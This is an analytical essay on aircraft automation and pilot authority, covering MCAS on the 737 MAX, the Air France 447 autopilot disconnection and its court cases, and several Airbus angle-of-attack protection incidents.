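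US regulations gave Boeing grounds for leaving MCAS out of the operating procedures. They say that these procedures must omit information that is not directly related to airworthiness or not under the crew's control, as well as anything that counts as basic airmanship. MCAS ran without any input from the crew, who were not expected to encounter it. Boeing considered the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser sufficient if MCAS failed.

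A serious argument for this view is that an airliner has so many automatic functions that a manual describing them all would make the important ones harder to find. A pilot whose trim is running away needs to stop it, and uses the same switches whichever computer is at fault. Asking the crew to identify the function first could delay them. Lion Air 043 also supports this view. Its crew had never heard of MCAS, but they used the ordinary procedure and landed safely.

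But the argument depends on the crew recognising an MCAS failure as a runaway, and the intermittent movements made that difficult. KNKT found that Boeing and the FAA had not considered a failure like the one on flight 610 in their discussions. It believes that the crews should have known about MCAS, and that they took longer to understand the problem because they did not. Even the successful crew went through 12 activations, and they had a third pilot in the cockpit who noticed the dive.

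The rule is a weaker defence than it looks. Boeing added MCAS partly to meet airworthiness requirements, so it is hard to call the function unrelated to airworthiness. The crew could also control MCAS with the trim switches, the cutout switches and the flaps, although they did not know about it.

The FAA's agreement also carries less weight than it might, because Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS, including its extension to low speeds.

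### Was disclosure enough?

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA decided that pilots needed to know about MCAS and how to counteract it. The FAA warned in an emergency directive that a falsely high reading from one vane could cause repeated nose-down trim. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training. The captain of flight 302 had his last simulator check on 1 October 2018, four weeks before the Lion Air crash.

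The Ethiopian investigators nevertheless listed the lack of MCAS documentation among their findings. The NTSB called this misleading, because Boeing had informed every MAX operator four months before flight 302. The NTSB is right that the trigger's existence was no longer secret, but how well the information had prepared this crew is disputed.

Telling pilots about MCAS probably helped. The crew of flight 302 used the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. The crew of flight 043 took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and the crew of flight 610 never used them. Three flights are too few to prove the effect, and the faults did not develop in quite the same way, but a faster response is what one would expect from pilots who had been told what to look for.

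It was not enough to save the aircraft, because a crew that knows how to stop a takeover may still have to undo its effects. In those 38 seconds the trim had gone from 4.6 units to 2.3. The cutout switches stopped MCAS from moving the trim any further, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, which was the easiest way to restore it. A crew that trims the nose all the way back up before using the switches can then fly the aircraft with little effort, but a crew that uses the switches first is left with whatever trim MCAS has reached and a hand wheel that may be too stiff to turn.

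## A hand-back without warning: Air France 447

The 737 MAX pilots had to stop a system that kept moving the tail, but on Air France 447 the automatic systems stopped working. Within about five seconds, two copilots had to fly an A330 by hand at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, but the pilots had no advance warning and no message explained the cause. The BEA reconstructed the flight partly from recorders that had spent almost two years on the seabed.

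### Ice inside the probes

The investigators found no fault in the heating of the three pitot probes. Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe without building up, but some enter the tube. In a dense cloud of crystals, they can collect there faster than the heater and drain holes clear them. The speed reading then drops, but usually recovers within a minute or two.

The certification rules of the time required icing tests with supercooled water, up to 30,000 feet and down to -40 °C. Airbus had added tests with ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition an aircraft may meet. On flight 447 all three probes iced up within seconds of each other. Because of this common-cause failure, the usual method of comparing two readings against one did not work.

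### From cruise to impact

At about 02:02 UTC the captain went to rest. The copilot in the right seat was the flying pilot, and the one in the left seat was monitoring. The captain had implicitly put the flying pilot in charge, although the monitoring pilot had more than five times as many hours on that type of aircraft.

At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The speed measured by one probe had been falling for at most a second and a half, and the speed measured by another for less than a second. The speed on the left display went on to drop from about 275 knots to 60. A gust rolled the aircraft 8 degrees to the right. The pilot flying said "I have the controls", moved the stick to the left and pulled it back.

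The aircraft was now in alternate 2 law, which made roll control more direct, and the flying pilot swung the stick left and right almost from stop to stop. The pilot also pulled back on it, and within ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, a rate it could reach at that height only by losing speed.

The blocked probe had just caused a false drop of about 330 feet in the altitude on the right-hand display, and the pilot may have first pulled back to regain that height. It is less clear why the pilot kept pulling. BEA offers several possible reasons, including stress, attention fixed on the roll, and an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

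Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds", then noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, and by 02:10:49 it was about 6 degrees up, with the angle of attack just under 5 degrees. The left speed display was working again. The aircraft had lost about 50 knots and was still climbing.

Two seconds later the stall warning started, and it sounded for 54 seconds. The flying pilot set full thrust and pulled back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. Over about a minute the stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed. The automatic trim was following the pilot's stick inputs, unlike on the 737 MAX, where it had worked against the pilots.

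Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. The captain came back 97 seconds after the disconnection, when the angle of attack was about to pass 40 degrees. The aircraft was soon falling at 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea at 02:14:28 with its nose 16 degrees up, moving down about as fast as it was moving forward.

### What the crew lost and what they could see of it

| Lost | Time | What the crew saw or heard |
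|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 02:10:05 | Red message and a loud alarm |
| Stall protection, through the change to alternate law | 02:10:05 | A text message among several others, and small symbols on the flight displays |
| Reliable speed | About 02:10:07 | No message, only the wrong speeds themselves |
| Automatic thrust | By 02:10:10 | Amber messages, and a chime every 5 seconds while the thrust stayed locked |

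The autopilot alarm was by far the most noticeable of these signals, so the crew learned that they had to fly before they learned why. The monitoring pilot then read aloud messages from the central screen, which listed consequences of the failure and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The BEA thinks this could lead a crew to see flying too fast as the main danger. The flying pilot later reduced the thrust, said "I have the impression we have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

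The computers had more specific information about the fault than the crew received. They had switched to alternate law because of a check designed to react to events such as the icing of several pitot probes, but no message on the screen identified the probes or the speeds as the problem.

The cockpit was also noisy. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning. One of the pilots pressed a lit button, which cancelled a different alert. The button that would have silenced the altitude alert was beside it but unlit.

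Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator a few months before the accident. In that exercise all three readings went wrong together, so the readings still agreed and no messages appeared. The crew had to notice that the speed did not fit the pitch and thrust. On flight 447, by contrast, the readings disagreed and the screen filled with messages. BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) adds that neither copilot had trained for this procedure, or for manual flying, at high altitude.

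### Why the stall warning stopped

The stall warning depends on the angle-of-attack vanes, which need a reasonably fast airflow to align properly. The computers therefore reject the vanes' angle readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false warnings, but it is sound only if a very low speed reading means the airflow is too slow for the vanes. In a deep stall, air reaches the forward-facing pitot probes from below, so the measured speeds can be far too low while the aircraft is falling fast.

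Just after the captain returned, the measured speeds became invalid, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was more deeply stalled than before. About half a minute later, the pilot flying pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

Lowering the nose was correct, but it brought back the alarm. A pilot trying one action after another could easily have concluded that it was making matters worse, though the recordings do not prove that this pilot did. The pattern was also inconsistent. The alarm started ten more times before the end, and the investigators linked two of those to a pull on the stick. The intermittent alarm made the situation harder to understand for the captain, who had missed the beginning.

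Bad speed data had already cut the stall warning short once. Within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, the flying pilot's first pull on the stick set the warning off twice, each time for less than a second, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?" With correct data, the first warning would have lasted about five seconds. The warning sounds when the angle of attack passes a threshold, which is much higher at low Mach numbers. Icing probably made all three Mach readings too low, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the real angle of attack.

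### What the flight director showed

The flight director's bars disappear when the computers lack valid air data. They return by themselves about a second after the data agree again, but may have a different target. Before the failure, they had been guiding the pilots to hold the cruising altitude. When they returned at 02:10:26, the target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and from 02:10:47 it was 1,400 feet per minute. The computers had evidently taken the aircraft's climb rate at the time as the new target.

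While the long stall warning sounded, the flight director bars pointed to a slightly higher nose, so the flying pilot's display seemed to contradict the voice calling "STALL". The BEA considers it likely that the pilot tried to follow the bars. But the nose was on average a little above them, so they can explain only part of the pulling back on the stick.

The procedure for unreliable speed requires the crew to switch off the flight director. Air France had split the Airbus version into an emergency manoeuvre, done from memory if the flight was "dangerously affected", and a checklist for less dangerous cases. A crew that went directly to the checklist got no reminder to switch off the automatic systems. The crew of flight 447 didn't call for either the manoeuvre or the checklist.

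### Thirteen flights that landed

Other crews had faced the same failure and landed safely. BEA studied thirteen earlier cases at five airlines in which an A330 or A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every crew could later use it again. Apart from five deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. The longest continuous loss of a speed reading was 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

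These crews did not diagnose the failure much better than the crew of Air France 447. Four of the thirteen did not recognise it as unreliable speed, and the recordings show no sign that any of them applied the procedure for it. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and many crews in a wider set of reports thought it was inconsistent with what they were seeing. The thirteen crews came through mainly because they kept roughly the cruise attitude or descended.

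A fourteenth case, an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, was much closer to flight 447. Both pilots pulled back on their sticks when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. But each time the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down, at one point hard enough to lift anyone without a seat belt off the floor. The aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The crew of flight 447 were therefore not the only pilots to pull back at first when startled, but continuing to pull through a long stall warning was far more unusual.

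Airbus knew of 16 such incidents between February 2005 and March 2009, nine of them in 2008. It kept the failure in the "major" class on the grounds that crews were trained in a procedure for it. EASA agreed in March 2009, two months before the crash, and decided not to make newer probes mandatory. Boeing had relied on a similar assumption about MCAS. Airbus's assumption could be tested against real flights, and on the thirteen that investigators later examined, no crew appears to have used the procedure.

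### Should the autopilot have let go?

In cruise, pilots mostly supervise, with their attention on the weather, the route and the fuel. When the autopilot disconnects, they have to control the aircraft while they work out what has happened, and surprise and lack of practice make this harder. An autopilot that stops when its data fail will also tend to stop in bad weather, when flying by hand is difficult. Arguably, then, a machine should not return control until somebody is ready for it. Pilots follow a similar rule when they hand control to each other, with one announcing the change and the other acknowledging it.

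A BEA simulation of the first 50 seconds without any pilot input supports this argument. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. At least in pitch, leaving the controls alone for those seconds would have been better than what the startled pilot did.

Air France 447's autopilot had no valid speed to fly by. In 1996 a Birgenair Boeing 757 took off from the Dominican Republic with a blocked pitot probe, and the captain's display showed 350 knots in the climb. The autopilot raised the nose and the automatic throttle reduced thrust to correct the false speed. By the time the pilots disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was losing speed and height, and it crashed into the sea. Ethiopian 302's autopilot had also steered by a false speed and lowered the nose.

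Some of the thirteen A330 and A340 flights support the same conclusion. On two of them, crews re-engaged the autopilot while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. On two others, the automatic thrust never disconnected, and the engines' fan speed swung between 48% and 100%.

These cases are good evidence that an autopilot must stop using unreliable airspeed readings to steer, but not that it must stop steering altogether. The A330 measures pitch and bank with inertial units, which sense rotation and acceleration and do not need the pitot probes.

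#### Holding pitch and thrust

Under the procedure for unreliable speed, the pilots set a known pitch and thrust, which together keep the aircraft at a safe speed. A computer could do the same for a minute or two while the crew found out what was wrong. On most of the earlier flights, the pilots did something roughly like this, and it was enough.

Freezing the controls at their last settings would not have worked on flight 447. The crew had just reduced the selected speed, so the thrust locked at 84% of fan speed when level flight needed about 95%. The computer would have had to choose a thrust setting suited to the aircraft's weight and height. It would also have had to keep the wings level, since the gust had rolled the aircraft within two seconds.

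Fixed settings become less safe with time. A strong updraught could carry the aircraft towards a stall or excessive speed, and without a speed reading the computer might not detect it. A pilot following the procedure has the same problem, so the risk is a reason to limit how long the computer keeps control, but hardly a reason to hand over at once. The pilot would still need to be able to take control at any moment.

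#### A speed estimate from other sensors

The angle-of-attack vanes were not iced up. An aircraft of known weight in steady flight has a definite angle of attack for each speed, so speed could be estimated from the vanes, though only coarsely at cruising height. BEA puts the relation at roughly 25 knots per degree in cruise and 5 knots per degree near take-off and landing. A half-degree vane error would therefore shift the estimate by about 12 knots in cruise but by only 2 or 3 knots near the ground.

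Airspeed can also be estimated from the aircraft's speed over the ground, corrected for the wind. Working afterwards with all the data, the investigators recalculated flight 447's Mach number from ground speed, wind and air temperature, and the result matched the recorded values well. In flight, however, the computers derive the wind from the same airspeed that has failed, so they would have to keep using the last good wind value, which becomes less reliable as the aircraft moves on.

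Neither estimate is precise enough for normal cruise, but either could show that a reading of 60 knots was impossible. Either could also have kept the stall warning working, because the computers could have used it to detect the false airspeed and keep accepting data from the angle-of-attack vanes.

#### Stating what has failed

The simplest change would have been to add a message such as "airspeed unreliable", since the computers already had a check that detected this kind of failure. The message might have led the crew to follow the right procedure, and so to switch off the flight director.

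It is uncertain how much this would have helped, because the crew knew within 11 seconds that they had lost the speed readings but did not connect that fact to an action. A message that named the procedure could have helped them do so, if they had read it. In *Time to Reflect* (Rosenkrans, 2012), the BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, drew the lesson from this accident that "warnings are not always perceived". A message also takes time to read, and the aircraft left its safe range in less than a minute, so a message would probably work best if the computer held pitch and thrust while the crew read it.

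Airbus has since developed a pitch limit for alternate law that addresses the movement that brought flight 447 down, but no A330 had it when the company described it in 2026.

### Acquittal and conviction

French investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019. An appeal chamber sent both companies to trial in 2021, and a Paris court acquitted them on 17 April 2023. The court found some errors of "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports, but they appealed against the acquittal ten days later.

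The appeal court heard the case from 29 September to 27 November 2025. On 21 May 2026 it convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris 2026, summary of the judgment).

Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus:

- Its central screen did not show a general message explaining the origin of the failure within the first seconds.
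- It had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall before the accident.
- It kept the failure in the "major" class. A "hazardous" rating would have made it possible to ground the aircraft.
- It was slow to inform the airlines about the risk from ice crystals.

The court faulted Air France for unsuitable training and for making too little use of its crews' reports from 2008 and 2009. It held that each fault had indirectly but certainly contributed to the deaths.

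The court accepted a design in which the autopilot disconnects, but held the companies responsible for how poorly they had prepared the crew to take over. This position is narrower than the argument that a machine must wait until the operator is ready, but it also places the duty on those who design and operate the system.

The court also rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the 2023 judgment had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted, and according to AFP the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The BEA had listed the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the causes. The two findings are compatible because a safety investigation does not assign blame, but the court's wording gives the crew a smaller role than the BEA did.

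The court and the investigators also differ in emphasis on whether the crew could still have saved the aircraft. The court relied on experts who thought the aircraft was recoverable at 35,000 feet, and concluded that a stall recovery procedure would have let the crew respond correctly. The investigators thought that by about 31,500 feet, only an extremely determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have regained control.

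On the day of the judgment, Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. It argued that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own submissions. Claims Journal reports that Air France said it would appeal too. According to Airways' *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court will decide whether the appeal court applied the law correctly, and it can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial. It will not re-examine the facts of the crash.

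## Limits on what the pilot can command: Airbus envelope protection

Air France 447 stalled after its computers had turned off the function that normally makes a stall impossible. On four other Airbus flights, the function was available but caused problems. It pushed the nose down on two aircraft that were not close to a stall and kept a third from raising its nose just before landing. On the fourth, it failed to act when the crew slowed down to test it.

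### How angle-of-attack protection works

In normal law, the stick sets how sharply the flight path curves. With the stick centred, the aircraft holds its path even as it loses speed, so its angle of attack slowly grows. The protection then takes effect in stages. The description below is for the A320 family and combines an account by the Flight Safety Foundation with the *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's accident investigators.

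1. The computers compare the measured angle of attack with a threshold called Alpha Prot, which falls as the Mach number rises.
2. Above the threshold, the stick changes its meaning and commands an angle of attack. If the pilot lets go, the computers move the elevators to bring the measured angle back to Alpha Prot. The automatic trim can go no further nose-up, and the speedbrakes retract if they were out.
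3. If the pilot keeps pulling, the angle reaches Alpha Floor, where the engines go to maximum thrust automatically.
4. With the stick fully back, the aircraft settles at Alpha Max, which is still below the stall angle.

An engaged autopilot disconnects when the angle of attack reaches 1 degree above Alpha Prot, and the protection then takes over immediately. The pilots see Alpha Prot and Alpha Max only as speeds marked on the airspeed scale.

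On an A321 flying at Mach 0.675, the angle-of-attack thresholds Alpha Prot and Alpha Max were 4.2 and 5.8 degrees. Once the protection was active, the aircraft would hold 4.2 degrees if the pilot left the stick alone, and the pilot could command at most 5.8 degrees by pulling it fully back.

To keep the aircraft within its angle-of-attack limit, the computers have to move the elevators, even when nobody is touching the stick. As long as the measured angle is right, the pilot experiences this as a limit on what they can command. If the measurement is too high, the same function can take control from the pilot and lower the nose of an aircraft in normal flight.

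### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit is one the pilot cannot exceed. In normal law, an A320 limits its angle of attack and will not bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g). Under Airbus's design principles, automation must not work against the pilot inside the normal envelope unless safety absolutely requires it, and the pilot must be able to use the whole safe envelope. On this view, a hard limit helps the pilot use that envelope. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce, without having to judge how close the wing is to stalling.

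Boeing designs its aircraft so that the pilot has final authority. The 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, has soft limits, which the pilot can exceed by using more force. If the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards a smaller angle. Close to the stall, the pilot can no longer trim the nose up and has to hold the column back against a growing load.

These labels describe what the designers intended, and the pilot's actual authority can differ. Boeing prefers soft limits, but on Lion Air 610 a pull of 103 pounds was not enough to overcome its MCAS. A crew can remove Airbus's hard angle-of-attack limit by switching off enough air data units, which drops the computers to alternate law. A pilot's authority therefore depends a good deal on whether the crew knows how to disable the system and, if not, how long they take to work it out.

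### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 with 303 passengers and 12 crew was flying from Singapore to Perth, cruising at 37,000 feet in clear weather. One of its three air data units began to mix false values, or spikes, into its output. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' report, found that the unit had often attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit marked the false data as valid and sent it to the other computers.

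The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain flew by hand. Stall and overspeed warnings came and went, though the aircraft was not close to either condition. The captain's speed and altitude displays fluctuated, so the captain used the other displays, which stayed steady. No message on the central screen indicated a problem with the flight controls.

Two minutes after the first spikes, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back immediately, but for almost two seconds the stick had no effect. The aircraft fell 150 feet in that time and 690 feet altogether. More than 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

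A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

#### How the spikes passed the filter

The A330's flight control computers receive angle-of-attack readings from three vanes and compare them 25 times a second. For most measurements the computers use the middle of three values, but for the angle of attack Airbus chose the average of vanes 1 and 2. Vanes 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the nose, so when the aircraft slips sideways both can be wrong in the same way, which would make the middle value wrong even if the left vane is correct.

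Two rules were supposed to keep a bad value out of this average. If vane 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored both and used the last good figure for 1.2 seconds. If the disagreement lasted longer than one second, they rejected the air data unit for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted one sample from the two vanes without comparing it with the third vane or applying the usual limit on how fast the value could change.

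The table follows the sequence that Airbus reconstructed in a simulator for the first pitch-down.

| Moment | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike, shorter than one second | Far too high | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began, with a second spike present | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
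| After the second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually back to 2.3° |

An angle of attack of 26 degrees would mean a deep stall, so the protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. Another function, which counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, added another 6 degrees. Together they used two-thirds of the elevator's nose-down travel. Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject the faulty unit.

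Airbus designed the filter to fix a problem found on an A340 test flight in December 1991. The earlier design, copied from the A320, could reject a correct left vane when both right vanes were temporarily wrong, so Airbus added the 1.2-second memory. It considered an old value usable in a manoeuvre for no longer than that, so the computers had to take a fresh reading when the 1.2 seconds ended.

#### What the safety assessment had covered

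According to the ATSB, Airbus had foreseen this result in its safety assessment, which listed a pitch-down command "that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and classed it as hazardous. Airbus identified only one possible cause, false data from two air data units at once, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. It had also considered spikes, but in its experience a flight had very few, if any.

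The event was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That rate is within the legal limit for a hazardous failure, about once in 10 million hours, but about 36 times higher than Airbus's own target of once in a billion hours. The true rate is uncertain because the estimate rests on a single event. By standard statistics, it could be as high as once in 5 million hours, which is above the legal limit.

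Other parts of the design kept the accident from being worse. Below 500 feet, the protection waits two seconds before it acts, and the computers would already have rejected a unit that produced a spike that long. The function that added the other 6 degrees works only at Mach 0.65 or above, with the landing gear and flaps retracted. When Airbus simulated a false activation just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even if the pilots did nothing.

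The crew never identified the source. The fault light for that part of the air data unit did not come on, and the central screen filled with messages faster than the crew could clear them. Maintenance staff in Sydney noticed that the messages had one unit in common, but did not recommend switching it off. The unit kept sending spikes until the end of the flight. Investigators later tested it and found nothing wrong. They considered whether a particle had struck a chip, as in the JetBlue case, but did not have enough evidence to decide.

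In December 2008 a similar unit failed in the same way on another Qantas A330. By then Airbus had published a procedure, and the crew switched off the unit's air data 28 seconds after the fault began. The aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, an A321 took off from Bilbao in rain with 109 people on board and all three angle-of-attack vanes working. Eight minutes later, in air at -35 °C, two of the vanes froze. The BFU found that one stuck at 4.2 degrees and the other at 4.6, which are plausible values for a climb, so nothing seemed wrong at first. But as the aircraft climbed and its Mach number rose, Alpha Prot fell towards the frozen readings.

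The captain noticed the band that marks the protection speeds rising unusually fast on the airspeed scale. The co-pilot, who was flying, reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. This is the right response when the aircraft is actually too slow, but here it raised the Mach number and lowered the threshold further. The co-pilot then disconnected the autopilot.

At that moment Alpha Prot was 4.2 degrees, and the computers were using an angle of attack 0.3 degrees higher. If the autopilot had been on, the protection would not have activated until the angle was one degree above the threshold, but with the autopilot off it activated at once and commanded the nose down. The crew could not have known that disconnecting the autopilot would have this effect.

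As with MCAS, lowering the nose did not end the push, because the frozen vanes could not register the change. Over 15 seconds the co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose fell from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below it. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot went off, the co-pilot reported that the aircraft was hardly responding. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the nose came up. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, having lost some 4,000 feet.

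#### Why pulling harder worked

Once the protection is active, the position of the stick commands an angle of attack between Alpha Prot and Alpha Max. To stop the protection from pushing the nose down, the pilot has to command at least the angle at which the vanes are stuck. At Mach 0.675, the 4.5 degrees at which the vanes froze was about a fifth of the way between the two values, so a modest pull should have held the nose steady if the commanded angle rises evenly with stick movement. The real control law must be less direct, since the co-pilot's stronger pull did not stop the descent in time.

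At Mach 0.79 both ends of the scale had moved down, so the frozen angle-of-attack reading lay closer to the top, and the captain had to hold the stick two-thirds of the way back to fly level. At a higher Mach number, Alpha Max, the top of the scale, could fall below the frozen reading, and then even a full pull would not be enough to fly level. Airbus warned operators of this a month later.

#### Fifty-four minutes to the off switch

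The crew flew on with the stick held back. The autopilot would not engage, the trim would not go further nose-up, and the quick reference handbook had no procedure for the situation. They reset the two computers that calculate the protection speeds, without effect, and exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians.

The aircraft's fault display listed the third vane, the only one still working. The flight control computers had already rejected its data because it disagreed with the data from the two frozen vanes. At the technicians' suggestion, the crew switched off the third air data unit too. Nothing changed, so they switched it on again. The technicians then looked at the three angles and suspected that the other two vanes were frozen. At 08:59, almost 54 minutes after the aircraft had levelled off, the crew switched off the second unit. The aircraft dropped to alternate law, the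 push stopped, and the automatic trim and the autopilot worked again.

The captain had therefore stopped the descent with the control the limit still allowed, but only switching off the unit removed the false limit. In December 2014 Airbus told crews in this situation to switch off two of the three air data units, and EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day.

### Two frozen vanes and no protection

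Six years earlier, two vanes had frozen at almost the same angle on another aircraft of the A320 family, and seven people died because the protection did not act. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft, a leased A320, to Air New Zealand. Three days before the handover flight, workers at Perpignan in southern France rinsed it without properly covering the vanes, and water entered the sensor bodies. On 27 November 2008, the water froze at about 32,000 feet. BEA's *Information Sheet I* records that the vanes then stayed in the same position until the end of the flight.

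The vanes were stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. The lease required checks in flight, including slowing down until the protection took effect. Airbus's manual called for doing this check at 10,000 feet or higher and for a briefing on the speeds at which to expect the protection. The crew improvised the check at about 3,000 feet during an approach and did not review the speeds.

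The captain pulled the stick fully back and waited. Alpha Prot is much higher at low speed than in cruise, so vanes stuck at about 4 degrees could not reach it however slowly the aircraft flew. The third vane was still moving, and it set off the stall warning at 99 knots. By then the automatic trim had turned the stabiliser to its nose-up limit. The captain applied full thrust, which raised the nose further. The control law then changed to direct, in which the pilot has to trim by hand. The display showed a message that manual trim was needed, but the captain did not touch the trim. The nose kept rising even with the stick fully forward. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

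The fault was nearly the same as on Lufthansa 1829. In cruise it triggered the protection wrongly, because the threshold had dropped below the frozen angle. At low speed the threshold was far above that angle, so the protection did not activate when it was needed.

The protection did not directly cause the XL Airways stall, but no crew would hold an airliner's nose up at 3,000 feet until it nearly stalled unless they expected the protection to prevent a stall. The BEA's findings, as the Aviation Safety Network reproduces them, also blame the crew for not stopping when the speed fell below the published values. Those values were the crew's only independent check on whether the protection was working.

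### Correct data just above the runway

Iberia flight 1456, an A320 with 143 people on board, had an accident while landing at Bilbao at night in gusty wind on 7 February 2001. Bad data played no part in it. The pilot flying was in line training and had 423 hours of flying experience. Below 200 feet the aircraft met strong gusts, first an updraught and then, at about 50 feet, a downdraught, according to FlightGlobal. It was sinking at about 1,200 feet per minute.

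Both pilots pulled back on their sticks to raise the nose. The aircraft did not respond. The captain selected full thrust to abandon the landing, but the aircraft hit the runway slightly nose-down, at up to 4.75 g. The nose gear collapsed and all four main tyres burst. Twenty-five people were injured during the evacuation, one of them seriously, and the aircraft was beyond economic repair.

Spain's investigators concluded that the activation of the angle-of-attack protection caused the accident (CIAIAC, *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport*, 2006). The gusts had abruptly changed the angle of attack while both pilots were moving their sticks, and the computers add the two inputs together. The designers had not allowed for this combination. Airbus changed the software, and the change became mandatory.

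At Bilbao, a brief rise in the angle of attack triggered the protection as if a stall were starting, at a height where failing to raise the nose was the greater danger. More reliable vanes would not have helped. On the A330, the two-second delay below 500 feet makes the protection less sensitive to such brief rises.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009 an A320 lost nearly all its thrust after hitting a flock of geese over New York, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had started the auxiliary power unit early on, which kept the electrical system and normal law working.

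The NTSB found that the aircraft was slow enough for the angle-of-attack protection to be active during the last 150 feet. The captain could therefore pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, which would probably have been fatal at that point. But a term in the control law that damps slow swings in speed and height weakened the response to the stick, so the aircraft did not reach the highest angle of attack that normal law can allow. It hit the water descending at about 12.5 feet per second, whereas Airbus had assumed 3.5 for a ditching.

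Sullenberger has since argued that a slightly higher nose would have softened the impact. This is plausible, though the gain would have been small. Without the protection, a pilot would have had to find the right angle by feel, with no engines and only one attempt. In the NTSB's view, the aircraft gave the best performance available for its weight and configuration at the time.

### The case for hard limits

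The argument for hard limits assumes that an aircraft is almost always worse off outside its safe range than inside it. This is very hard to dispute for angle of attack, because a stall makes any emergency worse. The claim is weaker for structural load. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice what an Airbus would have allowed. The tail was badly damaged, but everyone survived. A defender of hard limits can fairly reply that a protected aircraft might not have got into the dive, but the limit could still be harmful once an aircraft is in trouble.

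The case for envelope protection also depends on a computer finding the limits of safe flight more reliably than a frightened pilot does. The pilot of Air France 447 pulled back on the stick through 54 seconds of stall warning, and a working protection with good data would have made that harmless. But the computer's advantage lasts only as long as its data is right. On Lufthansa 1829, the pilots could see from pitch, thrust and speed that the aircraft was flying normally, but the computers, which had more authority than the pilots, relied on two frozen angle-of-attack vanes.

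The argument for not letting pilots override the limit with extra force is that those most likely to pull harder include pilots in panic, and the limit exists for them. But the same rule also binds a pilot who is right. On Qantas 72 the captain reacted correctly and at once, and his stick had no effect for almost two seconds. A soft limit, which extra force can override, would probably have reduced the first pitch-down without preventing it, and unrestrained passengers leave their seats within a fraction of a second. It would have helped the Lufthansa crew much more, because they had about a minute to use it.

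An override could use a guarded switch that removes the protection, instead of relying on force. A pilot could easily operate it on purpose but would find it hard to operate in a panic. The switches for the air data units already remove the protection indirectly. Both crews had these switches, but the crew of the second Qantas aircraft used them within 28 seconds, while the crew of Lufthansa 1829 took almost an hour, because only the Qantas crew had a written procedure.

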